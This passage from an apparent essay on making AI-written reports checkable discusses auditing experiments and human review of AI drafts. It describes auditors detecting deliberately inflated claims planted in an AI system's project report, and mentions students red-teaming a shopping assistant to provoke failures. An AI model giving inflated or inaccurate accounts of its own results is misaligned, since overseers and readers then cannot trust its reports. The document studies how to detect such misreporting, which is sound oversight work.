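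A larger experiment with AI auditors better isolates the effect of having the record. The experimenters took 50 claims from the system's report on another project and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored auditors by F1, which is high only if an auditor finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms. The strongest auditor model scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. Marking every claim as false would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was nearly useless for finding these errors.

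Auditors did less well with records from two other systems. In one, only three of six auditors noticed that a figure of 44.3% had become 58.7%, because the summary pointed to the file with the true value instead of stating it. A company that attaches thousands of pages of logs to its report may therefore help readers much less than one that links each claim to the relevant log entry.

### When a person edits the drafted verdict

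Many companies will want a person to approve an AI-written report before it goes out. Park and colleagues built their audit exercise around this arrangement. When a conversation with the shopping assistant ended, a detector flagged possible failures and gave each a category and a risk level. The human auditor confirmed or dismissed them. Another AI system then drafted the report, and the auditor could change its text, severity and verdict before submitting it. If the auditor and the detector disagreed, later readers of the results could see both judgments.

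Keeping both judgments visible is a good safeguard against a false appearance of agreement, but the students here rarely disagreed with the detector or edited a draft. One admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

AI help raised the students' average reported success rate at provoking failures from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they decided for themselves what counted as a success, so the detector may have influenced that figure too. They rated 43% of the assistant's replies as high or critical in severity with AI help and 14% without it. Some of that difference could come from better attacks and some from students accepting the detector's ratings.

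Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which versions of the agents took part. A reader could learn much more from a line such as "the reviewer spent four minutes on the AI's draft and changed nothing" than from "human-reviewed".

### Caveats can become boilerplate

If every report carries the same caveats, readers may learn to skip them. Todkar (2026) looked for this effect in *The Transparency Trap*, a survey of 52 people who rated short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text, bold text or a banner. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence between 3.12 and 3.40 on average on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. Some participants took a warning about AI errors as a sign of honesty and trusted the information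 more.

However, the survey is weak evidence of a disclaimer's influence, because the 3.12 came from passages that had no disclaimer.

The best reply to the objection is to leave out caveats that would fit any report. A reader can't act on "AI can make mistakes", but "the agent did not open the 22 files that handle refunds" shows what to check next. Software should fill in such statements from the tool log, because a language model could learn to produce specific-sounding caveats by rote. Readers would probably pay more attention to specific caveats, but the experiments above did not compare them with generic ones in security reports.

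### Cautious wording can bury real dangers

A maintainer who reads "possible flaw, not reproduced" may move on to something else, even if the flaw is real and serious. The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives this objection some support. People who saw source paragraphs rejected 11 correct answers per 100, compared with 1 for people who saw an explanation. If rejecting a correct answer did more than about twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the persuasive explanations would have produced better results overall than the full article.

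It may be better to trust a reported flaw too much than too little, since ignoring a real flaw can be far worse than investigating a false one. But wrongly accepting a claim that a system is safe is usually worse than wrongly doubting it, so writers should be especially careful with assurances.

A writer reporting a flaw can state separately how bad it would be and how likely it is to be real. Suppose an unconfirmed flaw has a 10% chance of being real and would cause 500 hours of damage. Its expected damage is 50 hours, so it deserves attention before a confirmed flaw that would cause 5 hours of damage. The writer could label it "Unconfirmed, potentially critical: investigate today" to convey both the uncertainty and the urgency.

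Curl's experience in September 2026 shows that careful wording doesn't prevent quick action. A researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. The maintainers consider a successful attack unlikely and a crash more likely, but they rated the severity high and shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six.

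Most of the same scanner's November reports turned out not to describe vulnerabilities. A maintainer who dismissed its reports unread because of its average precision could have missed the September flaw.

### Checking may cost more than it saves

Gathering evidence for every label takes time, and so does reading it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article spent about 20 seconds longer on each answer than people with the explanation. Over 100 answers, they spent 34 more minutes and made about five fewer mistakes. If both kinds of mistake waste the same amount of time, the extra reading is worthwhile only when a mistake wastes more than about seven minutes. This estimate is rough because the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A mistake in a security report could easily waste that much time, but one in a list of spelling corrections probably wouldn't.

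Report writers can also make their reports easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people as evidence that explanations help only when checking is easier than doing the task alone. Stenberg's advice to people who report flaws follows the same logic. They should begin with a short explanation in their own words, name the affected versions and include a program that triggers the problem. Otherwise the maintainers have to write that program themselves, so a finder who spends an hour on it saves an hour for each reader who would have needed to do the same.

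Reports take work to handle whatever their format. Stenberg accepts that handling them in public doesn't reduce the work per report, though more people may share it. Automatic checks can also be too strict. The program that checked AI-written papers left most of their numbers uncertified, and someone then has to examine those numbers or leave them marked as unchecked. A sensible limit is to supply all seven items only for claims that would change what a reader does. In the invoicing example, that includes the two reproduced flaws and the unread refund code, but not every file in which the agent found nothing.
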